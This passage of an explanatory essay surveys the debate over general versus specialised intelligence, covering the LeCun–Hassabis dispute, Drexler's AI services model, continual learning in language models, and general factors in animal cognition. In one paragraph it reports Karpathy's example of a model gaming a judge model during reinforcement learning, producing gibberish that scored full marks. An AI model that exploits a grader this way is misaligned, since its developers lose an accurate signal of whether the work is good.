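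A learner that prefers simple patterns might then do well on many different problems, and Goldblum and colleagues tested whether neural networks have this preference. In one experiment, they gave a kind of network designed for photographs tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and which links people click. They turned each row into an image by making each column a pixel. These images had none of the edges or shapes the network was designed for, but it still learned to predict the labels well. In another experiment, GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas to generate. Even untrained language models, with random weights, tended to produce simple sequences.

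They also answer the practical version of the argument, that an expert must choose a suitable learner for each problem. A program can make that choice by testing many models on examples held back from training. They calculate that with 20,000 such examples, it could choose among 100 million models, and the chosen model's accuracy on new data would almost certainly be within 3.4 percentage points of its accuracy on those examples. To a user, a program that picks the right specialist every time works like a single learner for all of those problems.

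This reply seems correct, and it means that No Free Lunch gives almost no support to the case for specialists. Wolpert's theorem doesn't distinguish specialists from generalists, because a protein program's average score over every possible labelling is also one half. The theorem implies that a successful learner must make some assumption about its problems. That assumption could be that proteins behave in a certain way, but it could also be that simple patterns are common, which applies to far more subjects.

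But Goldblum and colleagues' results are mostly about learning procedures. They trained their photograph network separately on each table, so they did not show that one set of weights can master both airline delays and links, or that learning either subject helps with the other. They also think transformers, the design behind most language models, are limited by how little computation they use on each input. Goldfeder and colleagues' argument about limited resources does not depend on the theorem.

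### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes. LeCun made the remark in the title on a podcast and called human generality an illusion. He gave chess as an example, saying people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

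Hassabis granted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The standard model of this ability is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and Hassabis described human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He also used the chess example to support his own view, writing that it is amazing that creatures who evolved to hunt and gather invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

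Goldfeder and colleagues reply in their paper that they haven't confused the two ideas, because humans have neither. They don't think it is obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines. Even if brains are, they argue, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

People can certainly learn only a tiny share of all possible rules. For example, a rule might take the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and return one more yes or no. There are about a million possible sets of answers, so the number of different rules is 2 multiplied by itself about a million times, which has over 300,000 digits. The only way to learn most of these rules is to memorise a list of about a million arbitrary entries. No human could do that in practice, and no computer could predict the missing entries from the others, because there is no pattern. Most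 of the rules that people can't learn are impossible for anything to learn from examples, so people's failure to learn them is little evidence about whether humans are specialised compared with a bee or a chess program.

Much of the disagreement seems to be about words. Both sides accept that finite systems must specialise somewhat, that people are remarkably adaptable, and that a computer plays better chess than Carlsen. LeCun says "general" should mean able to do anything, which he denies humans are, while Hassabis uses the word for something humans already have. They also agree more about current systems than the exchange suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that in January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, both men separately said that then-current large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and Hassabis described them as "nowhere near" it.

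Goldfeder and colleagues answer the complaint that they are arguing about semantics by saying that semantics matter a lot when a whole field is choosing its goal, and that a researcher who thinks of humans as general may aim only to imitate them. That is a fair reason to choose words carefully, but it can't establish whether a broad system would do better or worse than a narrow one at any particular task.

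Two disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on a vocabulary. The first is about timing. The Decoder later reported that Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, whereas LeCun told the podcast that people predicting it in a year or two were deluded. The second, which is older than language models, is whether the best way to get a very capable system is to train one model on nearly everything or to build many models for different purposes.

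### Drexler's services

Specialist AI systems could together give the world broad AI without any one of them being broad. K. Eric Drexler developed this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and called his model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, he said that the C in CAIS "does the work of the G in AGI".

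A service is a task that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a letter or designing an aircraft part. Drexler observed that large software systems already provide complicated services by combining simpler ones, and that companies do something similar. A chemical company needs experts in organic chemistry, finance, mechanical engineering and customer relations. They can train separately because little in one subject depends on the others. Drexler saw no benefit in merging their daily work into a single mind. He argued that doing the same work inside one giant AI system would reproduce the divisions between departments and merely make them harder to see.

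Drexler pictured all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service would cover a region of that space. A system that translated between French and English might cover a small region, and one that translated between many languages would cover a larger one. The overall system would represent each new request as a list of numbers, compare it with the lists for existing services, and send it to the nearest match. Online shops already match customers with products this way, and Drexler noted that the method can search millions of items in milliseconds.

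Some requests would not match any existing service. For these, Drexler proposed a second layer of services that would build new ones, either by retraining a similar service or by choosing a new design and collecting data for it. This would be slow and expensive the first time, but later requests of the same kind could use the finished service. Broader and slower systems behind that layer would carry out AI research. Drexler concluded that services of this kind, if they could be extended indefinitely, would already constitute general artificial intelligence.

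Drexler's system is more than a long list of programs because its second layer builds new services. Without that layer, it would be like the night porter's binder with nobody to write a new page when the hotel installs a new lift.

Drexler's doubts about a single broad system have held up less well. He wrote in 2019 that it was difficult to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise over the full range of human knowledge. It is now fairly easy to imagine, because a language model can summarise a contract and write a program with the same weights. His own favourite example, a translation service, also supports the case for broad learning. He said the service would translate better with deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because people write about all of these. Such a translator would use very broad knowledge to do one narrow job. Many other specialists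 may benefit from broad knowledge too, in which case the cheapest way to make a hundred of them could be to train one general model and adapt it a hundred times.

### The patchwork hypothesis

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI agents, which are AI systems that can carry out tasks using tools such as a search engine. All five authors work at Google DeepMind, which Hassabis runs. They suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this a patchwork AGI and describe it as a "state of affairs" rather than an entity.

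The main argument for specialists is economic. For the great majority of jobs, a cheaper model is good enough, so companies don't buy the best one. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a custom model might still cost slightly less. Demand would then support many specialised agents, and much of the progress would come from better ways of sending each job to the right one.

Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a report on a company's finances that none of four agents could have written alone. Agent A takes the request and asks agent B to search for news and official filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to look for trends. Agent A then combines everything into a summary.

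The example shows that agents can divide up a job, but not that they need to be different models. B, C and D might be copies of one model with different tools and instructions. Tomašev and colleagues mention copying as an advantage because it makes the members of a group less likely to work at cross purposes. A group of copies would be one generalist doing several jobs at once. The patchwork hypothesis supports specialisation beyond this division of labour only if the members have learned different things.

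Price is also a weaker argument for specialists than it looks, because a specialised agent may cost less per job but someone has to build it, test it and connect it to the others. Tomašev and colleagues say the network will stay sparse as long as agents remain costly to deploy, but could grow very quickly if shared communication standards bring that cost close to zero. They think the change might even be sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning work to existing agents.

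### When a group counts as one learner

Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing, because there would be no single system to test. They suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects. This is a sensible test of a network's breadth and its ability to combine skills, but the network could pass it without any member learning anything new.

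To count as one learner, a group would also need something like transfer. Suppose a roofer at a building firm finds that rain gets in around the pipes the plumber fitted. If the plumber hears about it and fits the pipes differently in the next house, the roofer's experience has improved the firm's plumbing. If the roofer only patches the leak, the two workers are still learning separately. Networks of AI agents could in principle be much better at transfer than firms are. Drexler pointed out that developers can pool the experience of many systems, train on all of it, and send every system the improved version. But this works easily only for agents that share a design. A protein model stores what it has learned in its weights, and there is no simple way to copy that into a model that handles contracts.

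A further test is whether the system itself learns new tasks. If the firm hires an electrician, it can take on electrical work, but the electrician learned the trade elsewhere. If it trains one of its bricklayers instead, the learning happens within the firm. When human engineers notice a gap in a network of agents and build a specialist to fill it, the learner is the network together with its engineers. Drexler's full model would pass this test, provided that its services for building services did most of the development themselves. Similarly, Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that hired people for narrow tasks as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the network set its own objectives and coordinated the work.

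A group of services can be a single learner even if it doesn't have a single set of goals. Drexler would object to treating the group as a single agent, because its members may compete, one may have the job of criticising another's proposals, and a client can always go to a rival. These are good reasons to doubt that the members share goals, but rival laboratories have no common goal and still learn from each other's published results.

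A group of specialists has the most difficulty with a problem that nobody recognises as needing two of them. In the financial report, agent A identified the need for filings, figures and trends. Drexler thought that managers need only limited knowledge of the subjects they coordinate. That is probably true of a chemical plant whose departments people worked out long ago, but much less likely to be true of the honeycomb dam. A bee specialist and a dam specialist could be in the same network for years, and no one would think to combine their knowledge unless some member knew a little about both subjects.

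## The case that current systems lack the ability to keep learning

People who favour a single learner and people who favour specialists mostly disagree about how much to teach one system. A third group thinks it matters more that the system stops learning. Developers release a model with its weights fixed, so it may be able to do many kinds of work at release but be no better at any of them a year later.

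### Skill and the speed of learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice data. We can safely assume that a person who plays chess well is intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using abilities that would also work on other tasks. A chess program may have no such abilities. Chollet thinks that people who call the program intelligent are confusing it with the process that made it, which includes the work of intelligent programmers.

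He defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over some scope of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience, and how far each task goes beyond the practice cases. In slightly simplified notation:

*I* = average over tasks in the scope of [ ω θ Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough at a task, and ω is the value we place on reaching it. *C* is a course of practice that gets the system to that level, and *p*(*C*) is the probability that the system follows that course. A system that often fails to reach the level therefore scores lower.

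The other three quantities use program length, as Legg and Hutter's formula does. Each is defined relative to the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *P*, for priors, is the fraction of that program's information that the system already has before it starts. *E*, for experience, is the total new and relevant information offered by each step of practice, divided by the program's length. *GD*, for generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the program's information that would still be missing given both the untrained system and the simplest program that handles every practice case perfectly. Chollet mentions a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest way to get as many sweets as possible, a rule that fits the past very well but is little use for anything that comes next.

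In a hypothetical example, three systems become equally good at a new card game, but one needs a thousand times as much practice as another.

| System | Games played | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 20 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 20,000 | 0.1 | 900 | 0.5 | 0.0006 |
| Well-read system | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The fast learner scores about 900 times as high as the slow one, though nobody watching them play could tell them apart. The slow learner's *E* is so large because it absorbs very little from each game, so the next game gives it much the same information again. The well-read system needed only one game, but it scores one-fiftieth as high as the fast learner because it started with nearly all the information. Many people suspect that language models are like the well-read system. By this formula, Chen and colleagues'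 two chess masters would get very different scores.

Chollet's score, like Legg and Hutter's, can't be calculated exactly. In practice, he recommends comparing systems with similar prior knowledge by fixing a level of skill and seeing which system reaches it with the least experience. It is hard to compare a language model and a person this way, because the model has been trained on far more text than any person has read.

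Chollet treats the procedure that trains a neural network as the intelligent system, and the trained network as a "skill program", a frozen version of what the system could do at one moment. A released model therefore seems to be a skill program, but one that keeps notes on a new game and plays better because of them could also qualify as an intelligent system. Chollet requires only that such a system have some internal state that changes with feedback, and he doesn't insist that the state consist of weights.

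Under his formula, the system also starts afresh on every task, though he says the formula could be extended to a lifetime of learning. It measures how quickly a system learns, so a system could score well while forgetting each task before the next. Most critics of today's models are concerned with forgetting.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaZero work, and Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI gained breadth from human writing but lost the ability to discover things for itself. Programs like AlphaZero learned by trial and error and found strategies that nobody had taught them, but only in closed problems with exactly defined rewards. Language models can attempt almost any task, but they mostly reproduce what people already know. Silver and Sutton expect the next generation of systems to combine that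 breadth with AlphaZero's ability to discover things.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton give two reasons why human data won't be enough. Developers have used, or will soon use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model, and human data can't contain discoveries that people haven't made yet. In their example, a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and it could have corrected itself only by testing its ideas against the world.

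Silver and Sutton want an agent to have a continuous stream of experience that lasts for years, whereas today little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. The agent would act through computers and instruments, learn to predict the effects of its actions, and receive rewards based on those effects. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who ate the cake. An expert who only reads the recipe will mark down good ideas they fail to appreciate, which limits how good the agent can become.

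Their main recent example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is good evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human examples. But a proof checker can quickly establish whether a proof is correct, while a health adviser might wait months for a result and still not know whether the advice or warmer weather caused it.

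AlphaProof also learned only mathematics. Silver and Sutton mention an argument that pursuing a single reward very effectively in a complex environment could be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal may require many skills. AlphaProof's environment was too narrow to test this argument.

They don't expect a long wait, because they think today's technology is already a sufficient basis, given the right algorithms. They also accept that an agent may adapt by changing its weights or by using feedback in its context, so they too wouldn't rule out a system just because its weights are fixed. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea at a company he founded, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reported at around a billion dollars.

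### Patel's editors

Patel (2025) reached a similar view after trying to use language models in his work. By June 2025 he had spent perhaps a hundred hours building tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good by noticing many small details and working out what his audience liked.

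He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends the student away, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never held a saxophone. Nobody will learn to play from the notes, however good they become.

The comparison is a little unfair, because playing an instrument is a physical skill and much of office work is already in writing. Patel's other example is more relevant. After he had rewritten a few bad paragraphs, a model would begin to make good suggestions, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. The coding tool Claude Code condensed long sessions into summaries to get round this, but it would then often undo an improvement that he and the model had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

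Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do his small business's taxes from start to finish, and that by 2032 it could learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He thinks the benefit would be enormous because copies of one model could work in every occupation and pool what they learned. A single AI would then in effect be learning every job at once, which no human organisation can do.

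In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel used the argument to criticize the companies' training plans. They were paying suppliers to build practice environments for web browsers and Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he wrote, this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. People don't rehearse every piece of software they might use. The dilemma is too simple, because practice on many programs might itself teach a model how to learn new ones, and a company can sell a model that is good at Excel in the meantime. Patel predicted that companies would release something called continual learning in 2026 and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years, which is roughly in line with his bet on 2032.

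### Karpathy's decade

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a more technical account in an October 2025 interview with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He compared a model's weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and its context to working memory. Patel said the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3 holds about 0.07 bits in its weights for each token it saw in training, and stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. The second figure is roughly 35 million times the first, which may be why models seem to learn so much faster within a conversation.

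Karpathy thinks language models lack a step that people go through during sleep. A person builds up something like a context during the day, and the sleeping brain seems to distil part of it into long-term memory. A language model returns to its original state whenever its context is empty. Karpathy suggested that each user might eventually have a small set of personal weights, which the model would update after reviewing what had happened.

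Karpathy objects to the obvious way of building continual learning, which is to have a model write reflections on each day's work and then train on them. He argues that a model's outputs are much less varied than they look. Any one reflection on a book chapter may seem excellent, but ten will be nearly the same, and a model that trains on too much of its own writing gets worse.

He also harshly criticised reinforcement learning. If a model solves a maths problem in three of a hundred attempts, training makes every step of those three more likely, including any wrong turns. Scoring each step separately would help, but when developers use a second model as the judge, the first learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one case, a model's maths solutions degenerated into "dhdhdhdh", and the judge gave them full marks.

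Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy said AGI was at least a decade away. In the interview, he estimated that it would take a decade to build an agent you could hire like an intern, and he listed continual learning among the abilities it would need, along with using a computer properly. He said the estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

Some items on that list changed very quickly. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* describes how he went from writing 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 to leaving 80% to agents in December, though he still complained that they made wrong assumptions and carried on without checking. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, treats the reversal as part of a much wider change of mind. Karpathy joined the AI company Anthropic in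 May 2026. According to Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*, by October he was writing that advanced AI could do in weeks what might once have taken leading experts years, but that most professionals still saw only a modest benefit.

Karpathy has revised his opinion of how useful agents are. He doesn't claim in these later statements that models have acquired the missing sleep-like step, so his change of mind doesn't refute his account of how they learn. It does count against the idea that models must learn on the job before they can do valuable work. Programming may be a favourable case, since the code, tests and project history are all written down where an agent can read them.

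### Context, notes and retraining

The main reply to this argument is that a system can keep learning even if its weights don't change while it works. A long context can hold recent events word for word, written notes can preserve the important parts for later, and the developer can train the next version on the rest.

By a rough calculation, a context of two million tokens would hold about 42 working days of conversation. This assumes four hours of conversation a day at 150 words a minute, which comes to 36,000 words, or about 48,000 tokens. A model could therefore keep a complete transcript of its first two months in a job, which no employee can do, but it would have to start summarising well before the six months that Patel has in mind. Video would fill the context much sooner. Even with a full transcript, the model might not draw the right lessons from it.

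Retraining could teach a system what the notes can't. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied to Patel that developers might fine-tune a model every week, and eventually every day, on growing amounts of data from real jobs. He gave even odds of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028, mainly because he expects AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* offers some support for that expectation. It reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and suggests that future versions of its model Claude could continuously improve themselves. But the amount of code is a crude measure, and faster research doesn't guarantee that researchers will solve this problem.

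Frequent retraining would also have to preserve old skills, which is difficult because training a model on new data can make it lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Retraining is also better suited to lessons that many users share than to one podcaster's taste in clips. If engineers must choose the data and design the practice tasks each time, the company and its model are learning together, rather than the model learning by itself.

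Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who also replied to Patel, thinks the gap between people and models is a matter of degree. He says people learn at work largely by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, and that models could do the same through reinforcement learning. Current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he thinks they are improving at both. He also thinks simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle Patel's podcast tasks already if somebody offered it as an easy-to-use product. He thought software agents usually failed for other reasons, such as getting confused.

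### What would count against the view

If Patel is right, a model in an unfamiliar job should stop improving once its notes contain everything that can usefully be written down, while a new employee keeps getting better. Companies would be likely to hand over many separate tasks to models but keep people in jobs that depend on long familiarity. A model should get much better at an obscure job only after its developer trains it for that job.

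His example of a video editor would make a good test. A model and a new employee could work for the same channel for six months and receive the same feedback. The model could keep any notes, but no engineer could build practice tasks for it. The channel's owner would judge both editors' work after a week and again at the end, without knowing whose it was. The owner would then give both editors a problem from the first week again to see which of them remembered the solution.

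If the model kept up with its weights fixed, the critics would be wrong that it needs to change them. If it kept up only by updating them every night, the critics would be right about what was missing, but Patel's date of 2032 would look too late. More exam passes or a longer list of tasks it could do on the first day wouldn't be evidence either way, because none of the critics denies that the models are broad.

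Video games may provide a quicker test. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the AI researcher Ege Erdil expects systems in 2027 that can beat any game on Steam, the online games shop. This would be impressive evidence that a system can learn new tasks if the games included ones released after its training and it needed about as much play as a person does. Even so, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

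## General and specialised cognition in animals

Researchers who study animals have disagreed for decades about whether natural selection favours specialists, as Goldfeder and colleagues claim. Some describe an animal's mind as a collection of separate adaptations, each for one kind of problem. Others think many species also have a general ability they can use on problems their ancestors never met.

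A single clever act rarely shows whether an animal is using a general ability or a specialised one. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (Lefebvre, 2013) describes how blue tits in Swaythling, a town near Southampton, began opening milk bottles on doorsteps in 1921 and drinking the cream. By 1949 people had seen tits do this in hundreds of places across England, Wales and Ireland. The birds may have been using a general ability, since tits did not evolve to open milk bottles, or they may have been using an old, specialised skill on a new object, since tits also tear at bark to find insects. Researchers therefore look at whether animals that do well at one kind of task also do well at unrelated ones.

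### The general factor

People who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The simplest statistical model of this pattern is

score = loading × ability + remainder

Each individual has one ability value, which applies to every test. The loading is how strongly a test depends on that ability, and the remainder covers everything else, including luck and skills specific to that test.

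Suppose a maze test has a loading of 0.8 and a smell test has a loading of 0.7. Scores and ability are on a scale where the average is 0 and the variance (the average squared distance from the average) is 1. To find the correlation between the tests, multiply the two scores and average the result over all the animals:

(0.8*A* + *R*₁)(0.7*A* + *R*₂) = 0.56*A*² + 0.8*AR*₂ + 0.7*AR*₁ + *R*₁*R*₂

*A*² averages 1. By assumption, the remainders are unrelated to ability and to each other, so the other three terms average zero. The correlation is therefore 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Ability accounts for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation in maze scores and 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in smell scores. Factor analysis starts with the correlations and finds the loadings that fit them best.

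In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017) distinguish two uses of this method. They write *g* for a general factor in the differences between individuals of one species, and *G* for one in the differences between species. Either can occur without the other. For example, one species might only be able to remember where food is, a second might also be able to resist grabbing the nearest piece, and a third might be able to do both and use tools. The species would rank in much the same order on every test, which would look like *G*, even though they differed only in how many separate skills they had. Conversely, some individuals of a species might do better than others across the tests, which would show *g*, without the species outperforming other species on every test.

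A factor also describes only differences. If every crow had exactly the same excellent general ability, crows would have no *g* at all.

Burkart and colleagues published their review with 28 commentaries, several of which questioned whether a factor reveals a general ability. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a cognitive trait. Arden and Zietsch (2017), in *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*, object on similar grounds. Their objection has merit, because correlations alone can't distinguish one general ability from a set of narrower skills that many tasks happen to share. Suppose two tests each draw equally on nine unrelated skills, five of which they share. The correlation between the tests is 5/9, or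 0.56, the same as in the first example, even though neither test draws on a general ability.

### The case for separate adaptations

John Tooby, who helped define the human cognitive niche, also became one of the best-known defenders of specialised minds. He and Leda Cosmides wrote that the human mind resembles "a confederation of hundreds or thousands of functionally dedicated computers" more than a single general-purpose computer (quoted in Egeland, 2022, *Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science*). Psychologists call each of these dedicated mechanisms a module, and the claim that minds consist mainly of modules is known as massive modularity.

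The argument for specialised cognition starts from problems that recur for many generations. A bird that hides food for the winter and forgets where the food is may starve. Natural selection will therefore improve such a species' memory for places, but this pressure doesn't favour birds that are cleverer in other ways. Burkart and colleagues say that food-storing birds have this kind of specialised memory, and that such adaptations typically don't extend to problems they did not evolve for. They also mention digger wasps, which measure a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. A wasp interrupted partway through has to restart the whole sequence.

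Modules should also be fast and use little energy. A general learner has to work out a solution slowly, may get it wrong, and probably needs more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy.

Cosmides and Tooby also argue from combinatorial explosion. If an animal has ten possible actions at each step, there are a million plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve. An animal with no built-in guidance would have too many plans to consider and would never act.

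This is a good argument against a mind with no built-in preferences, but a general learner can have some. Egeland replies that a general mechanism could direct specialised ones, and that the immune system probably works this way. Burkart and colleagues describe several ways evolution could narrow the possibilities while leaving the animal a lot to learn. For example, a hungry animal might notice small red things because they could be berries. Animals more readily connect later nausea with a taste than with a sound. Young animals follow their mothers and pay attention to whatever their mothers handle.

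Modules are also hard to recognise from behaviour, because a skill learned through long practice, such as chess or algebra, can become as quick and automatic as an instinct. Burkart and colleagues call these learned skills secondary modules. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. *Coexistence of general intelligence and specialized modules* (2017), one of the more supportive commentaries, calls the distinction between instincts and secondary modules essential.

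### The case for general mechanisms

Bolhuis, Brown and colleagues (2011), in *Darwin in Mind*, argue that simple learning by association is too widespread and too similar across species to fit massive modularity. Their main example is the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

change in expectation = learning rate × (what happened − what the animal expected)

If a bee finds nectar in blue flowers every time and has a learning rate of 0.2, its expectation rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.488. It learns less on each visit because the nectar surprises it less. Bolhuis and colleagues say this rule linking learning to surprise has helped explain hundreds of experiments, including studies of foraging honeybees, goldfish learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people drawing inferences.

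The rule is general, but an animal could have separate copies of it for separate jobs, much as AlphaZero had a separate network for each game. A bee that learns about flowers by this rule may be no better at learning anything else. Bolhuis and colleagues' evidence counts strongly against minds made of fixed instincts, but much less against minds made of specialised learners.

Records of inventive behaviour fit the predictions of a general ability better. Lefebvre reports that bird and primate species with many recorded innovations also tend to have many records of tool use. Among primates, these species also tend to have many records of social learning. The inventive species are not all close relatives. Crows stand out among birds, and capuchin monkeys among primates, though the capuchin lineage split from that of the great apes more than 40 million years ago.

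Lefebvre also repeats Chiappe and MacDonald's argument that innovation is unlikely to be a module. Selection can build a module only if the same situation keeps coming back, as winter does for birds that store food, whereas innovation means dealing with new situations. The argument is persuasive for specific solutions, since nothing could have selected for opening milk bottles. But selection could still favour simpler traits that lead to many innovations, such as boldness or a habit of poking at unfamiliar objects.

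### Seven primate species or sixty-two

The largest of these primate surveys supports a general factor across species. In *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, Reader, Hager and Laland (2011) searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of research for reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food). They added published records of tactical deception, giving them five measures for 62 species, and corrected the counts for how much research each species had received.

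All ten correlations between the measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. One component accounted for 65% of the variance, with these loadings:

| Measure | Loading |
|---|---|
| Tool use | 0.88 |
| Extractive foraging | 0.84 |
| Social learning | 0.82 |
| Innovation | 0.75 |
| Tactical deception | 0.74 |

The general-factor model fits these numbers fairly well. It predicts a correlation of 0.74 (0.88 × 0.84) between tool use and extractive foraging, which is what Reader and colleagues found. For tool use and innovation it predicts 0.66, and they found 0.56. High scores evolved independently at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. Species with higher scores also tended to have larger brains and do better in laboratory learning tests, which makes it less likely that the pattern comes only from how scientists write up field observations.

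Social and technical skills rose together in the survey, which is some evidence against the view that primates evolved a separate social intelligence. It is weaker evidence against massive modularity as a whole, because a species in a difficult environment might evolve better tool use, deception and social learning as three separate adaptations. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Modular Mind?* that the survey can't exclude this possibility.

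Amici and colleagues instead analysed the individual scores of 99 animals on 17 tasks in four domains. The animals came from seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. In the inhibition tasks, an animal had to resist an obvious but wrong choice, such as reaching straight through a transparent panel for food. In the memory tasks, it had to find food under one of three cups after 30 seconds or 30 minutes. In the transposition tasks, the experimenter moved the cups before the animal chose. In the support tasks, the animal chose which cloth or string to pull to bring the food closer.

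A species' general level of performance explained 17% of the variance, and its particular strengths in some domains explained another 17%. The remaining 66% was error. Adding differences between individuals explained less than 4% more. Orangutans did especially well at inhibition, and spider monkeys did especially well at support. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

Burkart and colleagues count this study as finding no evidence for *G*, while Amici and colleagues emphasise that the mind is at least partly modular. The results don't support one view over the other, because half of the variation the model explained was general and half was specific to a domain. Amici and colleagues had planned to interpret the species effect as *G*, but they later acknowledged that it might come from skills that several tasks share, such as working memory.

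The contrast with Reader and colleagues' 65% is also smaller than it looks. Individual animals' scores contain much more noise than species averages, and nine of the 17 tasks gave each animal three trials or fewer. When Amici and colleagues ranked species averages instead, the general effect rose to 24% and the domain effect to 32%. Their seven species were also all fairly strong performers, whereas Reader and colleagues' sample ranged from lemurs to chimpanzees, and a general difference is easier to see in a more varied sample.

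Most of the experimenters had tested only one domain, and one person had tested all three monkey species, so differences between testers could look like differences between animals. An analysis of only those three species still gave a domain effect of 13%, so differences between testers probably don't explain the result.

Researchers can't be sure which tasks belong to the same domain. *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs* used four tasks meant to measure self-control, but the results split into two components. Three of the tasks grouped together, and the fourth, which tests whether an animal keeps searching where food used to be, was largely separate.

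### Individuals of the same species

The evidence for *g* is strongest in mice. Burkart and colleagues report that a general factor usually explains 30% to 40% of the variation between individual mice, compared with about 40% in people. A typical set of tests includes learning what to fear, telling smells apart and finding a platform in a pool of water. Amici and colleagues object that such tests are mostly spatial, which would inflate the correlations between them. But the mouse factor also predicted success on reasoning tasks, such as working out what an unfamiliar item means by ruling out the familiar ones.

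Experimenters have also checked whether some mice score higher only because they are fitter or less frightened. One study of 43 mice compared the factor with 21 measures of exploration, strength, senses and stress. Fear and physical ability didn't explain the factor, though mice with higher scores explored more. In related work, a drug that reduced anxiety made mice explore more without improving their scores.

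The chimpanzee results conflict. Esther Herrmann's team gave 106 chimpanzees 16 physical and social tasks, and a later analysis found two factors instead of a single general one. William Hopkins's team gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees, used a different statistical method, and found a general factor that remained stable over two years. Herrmann's team also found no single factor in 105 two-year-old children given the same tests. Either young children lack the general factor that older people have, or the tests and the analysis were likely to miss one. The second possibility makes the negative result for chimpanzees much less informative.

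Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, found some support for a common factor in pigeons, as earlier studies had in other species. They chose pigeons partly because experimenters often give pigeons, people and other primates similar tasks, which makes the results easier to compare.

### *Portia*

The jumping spider *Portia* hunts other spiders, often in their own webs, where it plucks the silk to control the resident's behaviour. Its brain would fit on the head of a pin. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons by current estimates, while people have about 85 billion.

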